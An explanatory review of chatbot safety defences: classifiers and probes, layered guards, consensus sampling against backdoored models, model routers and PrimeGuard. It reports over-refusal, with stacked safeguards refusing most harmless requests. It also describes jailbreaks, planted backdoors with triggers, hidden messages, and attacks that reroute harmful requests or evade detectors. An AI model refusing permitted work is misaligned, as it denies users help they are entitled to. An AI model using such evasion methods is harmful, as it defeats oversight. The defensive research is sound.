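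An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was practical to run. On jailbreaks that used techniques missing from its training data, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 sampled real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the wider list covering all four kinds of weapon, they got false alarms on about 1.74% of traffic. A general-purpose chatbot's filter would need to cover many more subjects. In a later public challenge, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

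*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor filter, which reads the request and the answer together because attackers could get the model to write answers that looked harmless when read without the request. Any pool whose filter judges candidate answers in isolation would have the same weakness. Since all the candidates answer the same request, the pool can easily give its filter that request too.

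Reading both sides of an exchange took 50% more computing power than the older filters, so the researchers added a first check that uses little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more demanding filter. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the scores from both.

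| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column shows cost relative to the older design, which is set at 100. Anthropic says the final system costs about 1% as much to run as the model itself.

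The saving in computing power is clear, but the gain in safety is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. Finding one or none would happen by chance about 12% of the time, even if we treat the attempts as independent. The difference from the two-stage system without the probe could easily be luck.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate dropped 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design's rate at 0.073%, and a drop from that baseline to 0.05% is about a third.

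Pairing the probe with a separate classifier and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than doing the same with two separate classifiers, and the pair's errors were more independent. A pool of models is meant to gain the same advantage by combining models that fail on different prompts. However, a probe needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a service that buys answers from other companies' chatbots, as the 2023 system did, can use a separate classifier but not a probe.

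### Which combinations of filters work?

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested 15 defences against 19 attacks, alone and in combination. The defences included guards that read the request, methods that modify the request before the model sees it, and guards that read the answer. The study counted a harmful goal as achieved if any attempt within a fixed budget succeeded, and measured how much each defence reduced the share of goals achieved. It measured usefulness by having another model compare answers to ordinary requests.

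Among guards that read the answer, Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard alone by 70.8%. Blocking an answer if either guard flagged it reduced attack success by 83.7%. A rough calculation (33.0% × 29.2%) suggests the reduction would have been about 90% if their misses had been independent. Adding two more guards raised the reduction only to 87.6% and increased the loss of usefulness from 7.4% to 9.1%.

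Guards at different stages complemented each other better. The study recommends three combinations, depending on the operator's priority:

| Priority | Combination | Reduction in attack success | Loss of usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two request guards, a modified prompt, three answer guards | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Usefulness | Two request guards, two answer guards | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 s |
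| Low memory | Two small request guards | 86.7% | 9.6% | None |

These reductions were measured on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are old and easy to attack. The study then tested the combinations on two newer models, using different harmful goals and 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Without a defence, neither model refused any of the harmless requests.

| Priority | GPT-5.4-mini: reduction | GPT-5.4-mini: harmless requests refused | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: reduction | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: harmless requests refused |
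|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100% | 7.6% | 96.3% | 8.0% |
| Usefulness | 92.3% | 8.0% | 96.1% | 7.2% |
| Low memory | 90.4% | 1.2% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

Switching GPT-5.4-mini from the low-memory combination to the one meant to preserve usefulness improved protection by less than two points and raised refusals of harmless requests from 3 to 20. On ordinary requests, however, the low-memory combination lost the most usefulness on both models. An operator's choice therefore depends on whether users mostly ask everyday questions or sensitive ones.

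All the attacks were fixed in advance and chosen for their success against models with no added defences, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker designed prompts to get past these particular guards.

### What happens when the attacker targets the filters

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran that kind of test. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B:

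- a guard model that reads both the request and the answer
- two probes that read the model's internal numbers at different depths
- two checks for text that looks statistically unusual
- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a vote over several altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM

They then attacked each safeguard separately, with prompts built to defeat it, and recorded which of 100 harmful goals got through.

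For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlation between the two safeguards' records ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. For comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on the unprotected model. The average correlation between two of those runs was 0.62, because some goals are easier than others and the attack tends to succeed on the same ones. No pair of safeguards differed from this baseline by enough to show that they shared a weakness. The results also did not support the usual reason for stacking safeguards, which is that different mechanisms will fail on different attacks.

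The guard model's correlations with the others were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, because it blocked nearly everything and left almost no failures to compare. It also provided nearly all the protection. The table shows the share of harmful goals achieved over three runs and the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Protection | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
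| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The six other safeguards | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model lowered attack success by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, but more than tripled refusals of harmless requests.

Testing the parts separately would not have revealed this. Individually, the safeguards refused a combined 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The assembled system refused all of these and 23 more that no safeguard had refused on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the added instruction and the altered prompts, which change what the model writes and the input to the probes. On a separate sample from OR-Bench, the full system refused 398 of 400 harmless requests. Separate testing also underestimated how many attacks would succeed. Without the guard, 57% got through, compared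 with the 47% predicted.

The guard model's result also depended on the attack. Under a second method, in which another language model wrote the prompts, 19% of attacks got past the guard, even though this method tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. The same method succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model, so the guard made little difference. The value of m in the earlier formulas therefore varies with the attack, and an operator who measures it with one attack may badly underestimate it for another.

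Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which, like Vicuna-7B, dates from 2023. It refused half of the harmless requests before they added any safeguards and all of them afterwards. Newer models may refuse less often. With the combined defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the two newer models refused at most 8% of similar requests. But that study had screened its defences for their effect on usefulness before combining them, and its attacks did not adapt to the guards.

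## Can agreement between models guarantee a safer answer?

A filter can only block an answer it recognises as harmful, and some harms are impossible to recognise. A long program can contain a planted security flaw that no inspection will find, and an image can carry a secret message without looking any different. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares how likely each model was to write an answer and favours answers that several models could have written, without inspecting the answer itself.

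The eight-chatbot system returns an answer that passes its filter even if only one model would give it. Consensus sampling usually rejects such an answer, because that model may be compromised.

### How consensus sampling works

A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, and multiplying these gives the model's probability for the whole answer. This also works for text that another model wrote.

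The operator of a pool of k models chooses s, the number of models it assumes to be safe, without having to know which ones they are. It also chooses R, the maximum number of rounds. In each round, the system:

1. picks one of the k models at random and has it write a candidate answer
2. computes the probability that each of the k models would give that answer
3. returns the answer with the following probability:

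acceptance = mean of the s smallest probabilities ÷ mean of all k probabilities

If the system rejects the candidate, it starts another round, and after R rejections it abstains. It always accepts an answer if all the models give it the same probability, and never accepts one if the s smallest probabilities are zero.

### Why the risk has a limit

Call a model's risk the probability that it gives an unsafe answer to a particular request. Kalai and colleagues proved that the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof has four steps:

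1. Each model is equally likely to write the candidate, so the chance of drawing a given answer is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this mean. The chance of returning that answer in one round is therefore the mean of its s smallest probabilities.
2. The mean of the s smallest probabilities can't be higher than the mean for any other choice of s models, including the s models with the lowest overall risk.
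3. Adding this up over all unsafe answers, the chance of returning one of them in a single round is at most the average risk of the s safest models.
4. The system runs at most R rounds, so its total risk is at most R times that average.

The abstention rate also follows from the first step. Let Z be the sum, over every possible answer, of the mean of its s smallest probabilities. This is the chance that a round returns something. A round fails with probability 1 − Z, so all R rounds fail with probability:

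abstention rate = (1 − Z)^R

The proof holds for any set of answers that people might later call unsafe, so nobody has to define or detect an unsafe answer. It also holds whatever the other k − s models do, even if an attacker controls them completely. But the guarantee is only relative, so the limit can be too high to be useful if fewer than s models are safe for a given request.

Running more rounds makes the system abstain less often but weakens the guarantee. A tighter version of the limit replaces R with (1 − abstention rate) ÷ Z, which never exceeds 1/Z however many rounds the system runs. Kalai and colleagues also proved that no other way of combining the same models can abstain less often without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

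### A worked example

Suppose three models can give only three answers to a request: A and B, which are safe, and U, which is unsafe. The operator sets s to 2. Model 3 is compromised.

| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean of the two smallest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Acceptance | 75% | 67% | 0% |

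A service that picked one model at random would return U 30% of the time, whereas consensus sampling never returns it. Z = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5, so the system abstains 50% of the time with one round, 25% with two and 3% with five.

Now suppose the user sends a jailbreak that also works on Model 2, changing its probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The means of the two smallest probabilities become 0.1 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.4 for U, and Z becomes 0.55.

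| Method | Returns U | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| One random model | 57% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 40% | 45% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 58% | 20% |
| Consensus sampling, no limit on rounds | 73% | 0% |

With two rounds, consensus sampling is already slightly worse than a random choice. Two of the three models now usually return U, so favouring answers the models agree on helps the attacker. The theorem still holds. The risks of the two safest models, 0 and 0.8, average 0.4, and with one round the system returns U exactly 40% of the time.

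Setting s to 1 would block U in both cases, because Model 1 never gives that answer. But each round would succeed only 10% of the time, because Model 3 rarely gives A and never gives B. If an attacker controlled Model 3 and set its probability of giving either safe answer to zero, the system would always abstain.

### Why the method suits backdoors better than jailbreaks

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model and activated by a secret trigger. To defeat consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models. A jailbreak may need no such preparation, because some jailbreaks work on many models. Kalai and colleagues therefore say their method may be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks on current models.

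The size of the original risk also matters. In a talk on the method, Adam Kalai (2025) of OpenAI gave 5% as a rough figure for the chance of jailbreaking one of today's models. Ten times that is 50%, which is too high to guarantee a safe answer. But if a safe model would write a particular security flaw only once in a billion answers, ten times the risk is still one in 100 million.

The limit on rounds applies to each request separately, so repeated attempts add to the risk. In the jailbreak example with R = 1, an attacker who resends the prompt after every abstention eventually receives U 73% of the time, the same rate as with no limit. A service would also have to restrict resending, which could frustrate ordinary users who got no answer.

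Consensus sampling can also make over-refusal worse, because it treats a refusal as an answer like any other. Suppose two of three models refuse a harmless question 90% of the time, in identical words, and the third always helps. Suppose also that all three give the same answer when they help. Choosing a model at random would produce a refusal 60% of the time. With s set to 2, 82% of the answers consensus sampling returned would be refusals.

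Agreement is also weak evidence of truth. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of polling many model answers on five benchmarks. Polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. This doesn't contradict the consensus sampling theorem, because the polling methods don't use that algorithm's acceptance rule and the theorem concerns risk relative to the safest models, not accuracy.

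### When models word the same answer differently

How often the system abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is the smaller of the probabilities they assign to each possible answer, summed over all answers. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same answer.

Kalai and colleagues showed that when two models in a pool of three are safe and s is 2, Z is at least half the overlap between the two safe models, whatever the third model does. In the first example, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so Z must be at least 0.45. The general result requires a majority of the models to be safe.

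However, two answers with the same meaning count as different if even one word differs. Suppose two models make a series of independent choices between two equally good words. One picks the first word 60% of the time and the other picks it 40%. Their probability distributions overlap by 80% for one choice, 31% for 25 and 4.4% for 100.

If those were the two safe models in a pool of three, Z could be as low as 2.2%. The system would then need about 135 rounds to answer 95% of requests, and even the sharper limit would allow 43 times the average risk of the safest models. Real models may do better, because they tend to keep following the convention already used in an answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

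Consensus sampling builds on an algorithm for copyright protection that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) described in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They trained two language models on separate halves of a dataset, so that only one model would see a passage that appeared only once. To combine the models, they took the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible next token and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

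For the paper's larger pair of models, with 350 million parameters each, the average limit was 0.228 per token on a logarithmic scale. By the paper's rough calculation, the combined model could therefore be up to 2^0.228, or 1.17, times as likely to write each token as a model that had never seen the passage. Over 100 tokens, this upper limit grows to about 7 million times.

Multiplying the risk by 7 million may be acceptable for copyright, because the same rough method gives a model only about a 1 in 2^322 chance of reproducing 100 tokens of a passage it has never seen. Harmful advice can be worded in countless ways, so even a fairly safe model may have a much higher total chance of giving it. Multiplying that chance by 7 million would leave no useful guarantee.

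Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. Short or tightly constrained answers help, and a yes-or-no question removes the wording problem. For longer answers, a small trusted model could write the text while larger models provide hints or check the result. An operator could also make acceptance up to 2^L times as likely, which would reduce abstention but raise the limit on risk by the same factor.

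Later work on copyright handles long text better. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) keeps a powerful model's choice of each token close to that of a weaker model trained only on permitted text. This closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. One version works with individual bytes, so it can combine models that divide text into different tokens. But the operator has to know in advance which model is safe, while consensus sampling needs only an assumption about how many are.

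### Access to the probabilities

Consensus sampling needs every model to score every candidate, including those that other models wrote. Many commercial services don't allow this. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini models provided token probabilities in version 2.5 Pro but not from version 3.0 Pro onward, and Anthropic's Claude has never provided them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services report probabilities for tokens their own model generates but not for text supplied to it. A pool like the one in the 2023 test therefore could not use consensus sampling, although an operator running models with downloadable weights could.

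When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer is an average over all the reasoning that might have led to it, which is impractical to compute exactly. Vyas and colleagues faced a similar problem with image generators, which can reach the same picture by many paths. The system could score the reasoning and the answer together, but two models are even less likely to write the same reasoning than the same answer.

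### What the experiments tested

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments, neither of which used chatbot answers. One used random 64-bit strings from three artificial sources, two of them safe and a third that hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in each string. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more than short ones, as the theory predicts. By chance, a safe source produces a given 16-bit secret only about once in 65,536 strings, but it produces a one-bit secret half the time, so the method has little basis for rejecting strings that contain the one-bit secret.

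The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an image-generating model with downloadable weights. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images and a third generated a normal-looking image that hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number.

| Method | Images with a hidden number | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| One random source | 33% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% | 23% |
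| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% | 10% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the results are compatible with a true rate of hidden numbers as high as 12%. The theory gives a better reason to expect a rate near zero, because the setup was very favourable. Both safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect. The compromised source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0. Z was therefore almost exactly 0.5, which gives expected abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results fit these rates, given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It doesn't show how much separately developed models would overlap.

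*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from language models, although it tests a backdoor detector and not consensus sampling. The detector uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. The probability of accepting a token equals the overlap between the two models' next-token probability distributions at that point.

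Wen and colleagues tested a large Qwen model with a backdoor, using a clean, smaller Qwen model to propose tokens. The large model accepted 66% of the proposed tokens it checked on ordinary prompts but only 12% when the trigger was present. When both models had the same backdoor, acceptance on triggered prompts rose to about 91%. Comparing models can therefore expose a backdoor in one of them, but a shared backdoor looks like strong agreement. Related models can also differ considerably on ordinary prompts, where the large model rejected 34% of the tokens it checked.

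The detector scored only 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on a backdoor that made the model promote a brand in otherwise normal text. When Wen and colleagues trained a backdoored model to stay close to the small model, the backdoor still worked 92% of the time and the detector scored only 0.56. This result suggests that an attacker can hide a backdoor without weakening it, although they conclude the opposite. Consensus sampling should be harder to fool this way, because a single very unlikely token lowers the probability of the whole answer, whereas the detector averages over all the tokens it checks.

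### Can the system avoid abstaining?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version called Reliable Consensus Sampling that always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists the candidates that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. It then adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave each shortlisted candidate and returns the one with the highest total.

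This changes the guarantee. With ρ as the chance that the final step returns an unsafe answer, the new limit is:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

The added term is small only when the models overlap enough that the original method would rarely abstain. Cui and colleagues argue that the term becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is greater than zero, but Z can still be very small. If Z is 1% and R is 5, all five rounds fail 95% of the time, so nearly every answer comes from the final step, where the original guarantee doesn't apply.

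In the first worked example, the new method can return U, which the original method never does. With one round, the new method returns its only candidate whether or not that candidate passed. This is the same as choosing a model at random, so it returns U 30% of the time. With two rounds, it returns U 21% of the time. Whenever both candidates fail and at least one is U, the final step picks U, because Model 3 gives U a probability of 0.9 and no model gives A or B more than 0.6. More rounds would help because the shortlist would be more likely to exclude U.

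The published tests appear to favour the new method strongly. Cui and colleagues based the safe models' probabilities on three Qwen models and altered those probabilities to create the unsafe models. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs that returned an answer from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. The share of runs that returned an answer from an unsafe model is 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

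| Test | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The new method gave many more answers from safe models, but it also returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often. Which method is better depends on the consequences of abstaining. Abstaining on a school mathematics question wastes the user's time, while an answer from a compromised model could do far more harm. These figures also don't measure how many answers were unsafe, because compromised models can still give harmless answers and safe models occasionally give harmful ones.

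Cui and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or go on to the final step. This would halve the added term in the limit. For services that can't obtain probabilities, they propose asking each model to rate its support for every candidate. The proof depends on the true probability of drawing each answer, so it would not cover this version, in which a compromised or jailbroken model could give a harmful answer any rating.

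## Does it help to choose the model by the content of the request?

A router reads the request, predicts which model in the pool will handle it best, and calls only that model. Unlike random choice, routing can beat the best single model on a fixed list of jailbreaks if the models have different weaknesses and the router predicts them well enough.

### What a router could gain

Suppose a router sends a request to the cautious Llama-3-8B if it classifies the request as harmful, and to the permissive DeepSeek-R1-7B otherwise. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both models' error rates. The table is based on the assumption that the router's mistakes are independent of which requests each model gets wrong.

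| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice between the two | 5.7% | 15.0% |
| Router that is right 95% of the time | 0.80% | 1.8% |
| Router that is always right | 0.26% | 0.30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B alone | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Both routers do far better than random choice. But even the one that is always right gives more unsafe answers than Qwen alone, so a router can't make up for leaving the best model out of the pool. A router that could also predict which model would fail on each request might do better.

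A jailbreak often disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, and the disguise may work on the router too. If the router misclassifies half of these requests, the rate of unsafe answers returns to 15%. If it misclassifies all of them, they all go to DeepSeek and the rate is 29.7%, about twice the rate when the model is chosen at random.

### What cost-saving routers do with harmful requests

Developers mostly build routers to save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested five such routers on 50 harmful requests. Three were open-source and had been trained on about 80,000 comparisons between chatbots' answers made on a public website, plus 120,000 artificial comparisons. The other two were commercial routers from Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models.

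| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (scores how well each model suits a request) | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B trained as a classifier | 48% |
| Amazon's router for Anthropic models | 10% |
| Amazon's router for Meta models | 69.3% |
| Coin toss | 50% |

The open-source tests used GPT-4o as the stronger model and Mistral-7B as the weaker one. Mistral gave a harmful answer to every harmful request, while GPT-4o gave none when the wording was plain. The matrix-factorisation router would therefore have given harmful answers to 96% of the plainly worded requests, compared with 50% for choosing between the two models at random and none for GPT-4o alone. Persuasive rewordings, however, succeeded against GPT-4o 60% of the time.

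The models are old and the test is small. The 69.3% can't come from 50 requests, so it must be based on a different count. But the gap between 4% and a coin toss is far too large to be due to chance.

The open-source routers seem to have learned to route requests by subject rather than difficulty. They sent almost all mathematics and programming questions to GPT-4o, including trivial ones that the weaker model could answer equally well. Kassem and colleagues also found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to the weaker model closely resembled examples in the training data, and suggest that someone may have planted a backdoor in that data. A simpler explanation is that the training data recorded which answer was better overall, which did little to teach the routers to treat safety separately.

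### Predicting safety and usefulness separately

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built a router called SCRouter to correct this. They tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found that the safest were often not the most useful. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised in security, ranked first for security and ninth for usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for security and fourth for usefulness.

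SCRouter first estimates the probability, w, that a request is security-sensitive. It then predicts how useful and how secure each model's answer would be, and combines the two:

score = (1 − w) × usefulness + w × security

Suppose model A scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.5 for security, and model B scores 0.6 and 0.95. If w is the weight on security, A scores higher overall for an ordinary question with w = 0.1 (0.86 to 0.64), while B scores higher for a suspicious one with w = 0.9 (0.92 to 0.54). The full system also subtracts a penalty for cost and chooses a maximum answer length, since a safe reply to a harmful request is often a short refusal.

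Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured how far each system closed the gap between random choice and a perfect router, averaged over a range of costs. SCRouter closed 60.9% of the gap, and the best earlier router closed 48.0%. On security requests alone, the figures were 72.0% and 39.1%. These requests included tests of bias, privacy and moral judgement as well as jailbreaks.

SCRouter's security score fell from 72.0% to 47.3% on requests from sources missing from the training data, mainly because it mistook about a quarter of the security requests for ordinary questions. It recognised 74.2% of them, compared with 99.6% of those from familiar sources. The earlier router that had scored 39.1% fell to 0.3%, no better than chance, and several others did worse than chance.

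This measure doesn't show whether SCRouter beat the best single model. Suppose random choice succeeds on 40% of requests and a perfect router on 90%. A router that closes 60.9% of that gap succeeds on about 70%, so an operator with one model that succeeds on 75% would be better off using that model alone.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A comparison with the best single model depends on how researchers choose that model. Bhatti and Vaddina distinguish an honest baseline, the model that did best on the training data, from one chosen with hindsight, the model that did best on the test data.

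Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of the training requests and 30% of the test requests, while model B does so for 15% and 5%. An operator who has only the training results would choose A and get a rate of 30% on the test requests. A researcher who looks at the test results first would choose B and report 5%. A router that gives harmful answers to 20% of the test requests would do better than A, the baseline an operator could have chosen, but worse than B, the baseline chosen with hindsight.

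Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Their router estimated from a request's wording how likely each model was to answer harmfully, then picked the model with the lowest estimate. They tested it on categories absent from its training data, to imitate new kinds of harmful request. The table shows average rates of harmful answers.

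| | Pools of 2 models | Pool of 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline chosen with hindsight | 18.7% | 0% |
| Honest baseline | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Router compared with hindsight baseline | 3.6 points higher | 8.2 points higher |
| Router compared with honest baseline | 0.7 points lower | 3.1 points lower |

Whether the router appears to help or hurt therefore depends on the baseline. In each group of test requests, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, so no router could have beaten the hindsight baseline.

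Even the advantage over the honest baseline owed almost nothing to reading individual requests. The router ranks models by a mixture of two estimates:

score = λ × predicted harm on this request + (1 − λ) × average predicted harm

If λ is 0, each model's score is the same for every request, so the router always picks the same model. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on the training data, the best value was nearly always 0. In pools of two, the router sent every test request to the honest baseline's model about 91% of the time. In the pool of 44, it did so for three of the five groups of test requests. When the router beat this baseline, it was usually by sending every request to a single safer model. This accounted for 98% of the gain in pools of two and all of the gain in larger pools.

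In pools of two, a perfect router would have cut the honest baseline's rate by about eight percentage points, but the actual router cut it by only 0.7. The router did much better when training and test requests came from the same categories, beating even the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Routing may therefore suit a service whose requests change little, but people who write jailbreaks have a strong incentive to try new kinds of request.

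The size of these effects also depends on which AI judge rates the answers. The table counts an answer as harmful if either of two judges rated it harmful. With the GPT judge alone, the router's 3.1-point advantage in the pool of 44 disappears, and with the Llama judge alone it shrinks to 1.0 point.

Measuring only harm also misses refusals of harmless requests. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest rate of harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A router that minimises only harm would favour such a model.

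Routing helps even less against prompt injection, because the attack often arrives after the router has chosen a model. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that, on a set of tests for AI agents, a perfect router would lower the rate of successful attacks by at most two percentage points, because one model in the pool was already close to perfect.

### How attackers can influence the router

If the router follows fixed rules, resending a prompt won't get it to a different model. However, *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) showed that adding text to a request can make a router send it to the model the attacker wants.

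*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three harms that can come from manipulating the choice of model. An intermediary who tampers with other people's requests could send easy ones to an expensive model, which raises the operator's costs, or hard ones to a weak model, which lowers the quality of the answers. A malicious user could steer a harmful request to the model least likely to refuse it.

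They tested four open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, and set each router to split requests about evenly between the two. The table gives results for the matrix-factorisation router against an attacker who could see its scores.

| Harm | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | Mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o | 50% | 99.6% |
| Lower quality | Mathematics questions answered correctly | 38% | 15.1% |
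| Weaker safety | Harmful prompts that got a harmful answer | 42.8% | 73.4% |

The researchers tested safety with 50 harmful requests, each in plain wording and in four jailbreak versions. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these prompts and Mixtral alone to 76%. Before anyone manipulated them, the four routers gave harmful answers to between 40.4% and 45.2%. That is about the same as choosing between the two models at random, which would give 43.2%, and about four times the rate of GPT-4o alone.

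Manipulating the matrix-factorisation router raised its rate close to Mixtral's own, which is roughly the most an attacker can gain by rerouting alone. The other three routers were harder to steer toward the weaker model, and the best attack on each raised its rate to between 51% and 59%. Some attacks on the router built from Llama-3-8B instead sent more of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o.

As a defence, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a detector that screens requests before they reach the router. They trained it on pairs of requests to tell whether the two are of the same kind (both ordinary or both manipulated). The detector compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if more than half of the comparisons suggest manipulation. This takes about 0.009 seconds.

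The detector was almost perfectly accurate on four sets of questions and cut the success rate of rerouting attempts from nearly 100% to zero. The paper gives the detector's average false-alarm rate as under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another. The comparison with known ordinary requests matters, because a simpler detector that judged each request by itself wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary questions on two of the sets.

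When the four routers voted on where to send each request, 99% to 100% of the attacks still worked, because text that misled one router usually misled the others. Co-failure can therefore defeat a pool of routers as well as a pool of models.

The researchers also tested attackers who designed their text to get past the detector. An attacker who could see only the router's and detector's scores never succeeded, but one with full access to their internal workings succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. An operator who uses a publicly available router and detector should expect attackers to have that access.

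These tests leave the safety problem largely unresolved. They measured whether the detector stopped ordinary questions from reaching the expensive model, but not whether it stopped harmful requests from reaching the weaker one. The detector also checks only for manipulation, so it would not stop the roughly half of harmful prompts that the routers sent to Mixtral even without manipulation.

### Routing between copies of one model

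An operator can avoid including a weaker model in the pool by routing between copies of the same model with different instructions. *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this design. One copy, the guard, receives the request and the operator's safety rules. It classifies the request by whether answering would clearly break the rules, might break them or would not break them, and writes short advice on how to respond.

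If the guard finds no violation, a second copy of the model receives the request with instructions to be helpful. If the guard finds a clear violation, the second copy receives advice to refuse politely. In doubtful cases, the guard reconsiders the request and writes the answer itself. The method therefore needs at least two model calls per request, but no retraining.

On Mixtral-8x22B, the largest of the three models tested, PrimeGuard raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 60.8% to 97.0%. Average helpfulness on ordinary requests rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.29 out of 5. The next table shows the share of 50 harmful goals that an automated attack achieved by repeatedly revising its prompts. It also shows the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that each model refused.

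| Model | Attack success, model alone | Attack success, PrimeGuard | Over-refusal, model alone | Over-refusal, PrimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 100% | 8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 38% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not reported | Not reported | 12% | 20% |

PrimeGuard improved both measures only on the largest model, where over-refusal seems to have fallen by a single request. (Elsewhere the paper equates 10.4% with 13 refusals, which implies a test of 125 requests.) The smaller models were probably worse at judging which requests were risky.

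One comparison on Mistral-7B helps to separate the effect of routing from that of the extra check. Manczak and colleagues treated every request as doubtful, so the guard always reconsidered it. Unsafe responses fell from 48 to 32 and refusals of harmless requests from 13 to 5, but helpfulness dropped from 4.01 to 3.5. In this test, the extra check improved safety more than routing did, while routing preserved fuller answers to ordinary questions.

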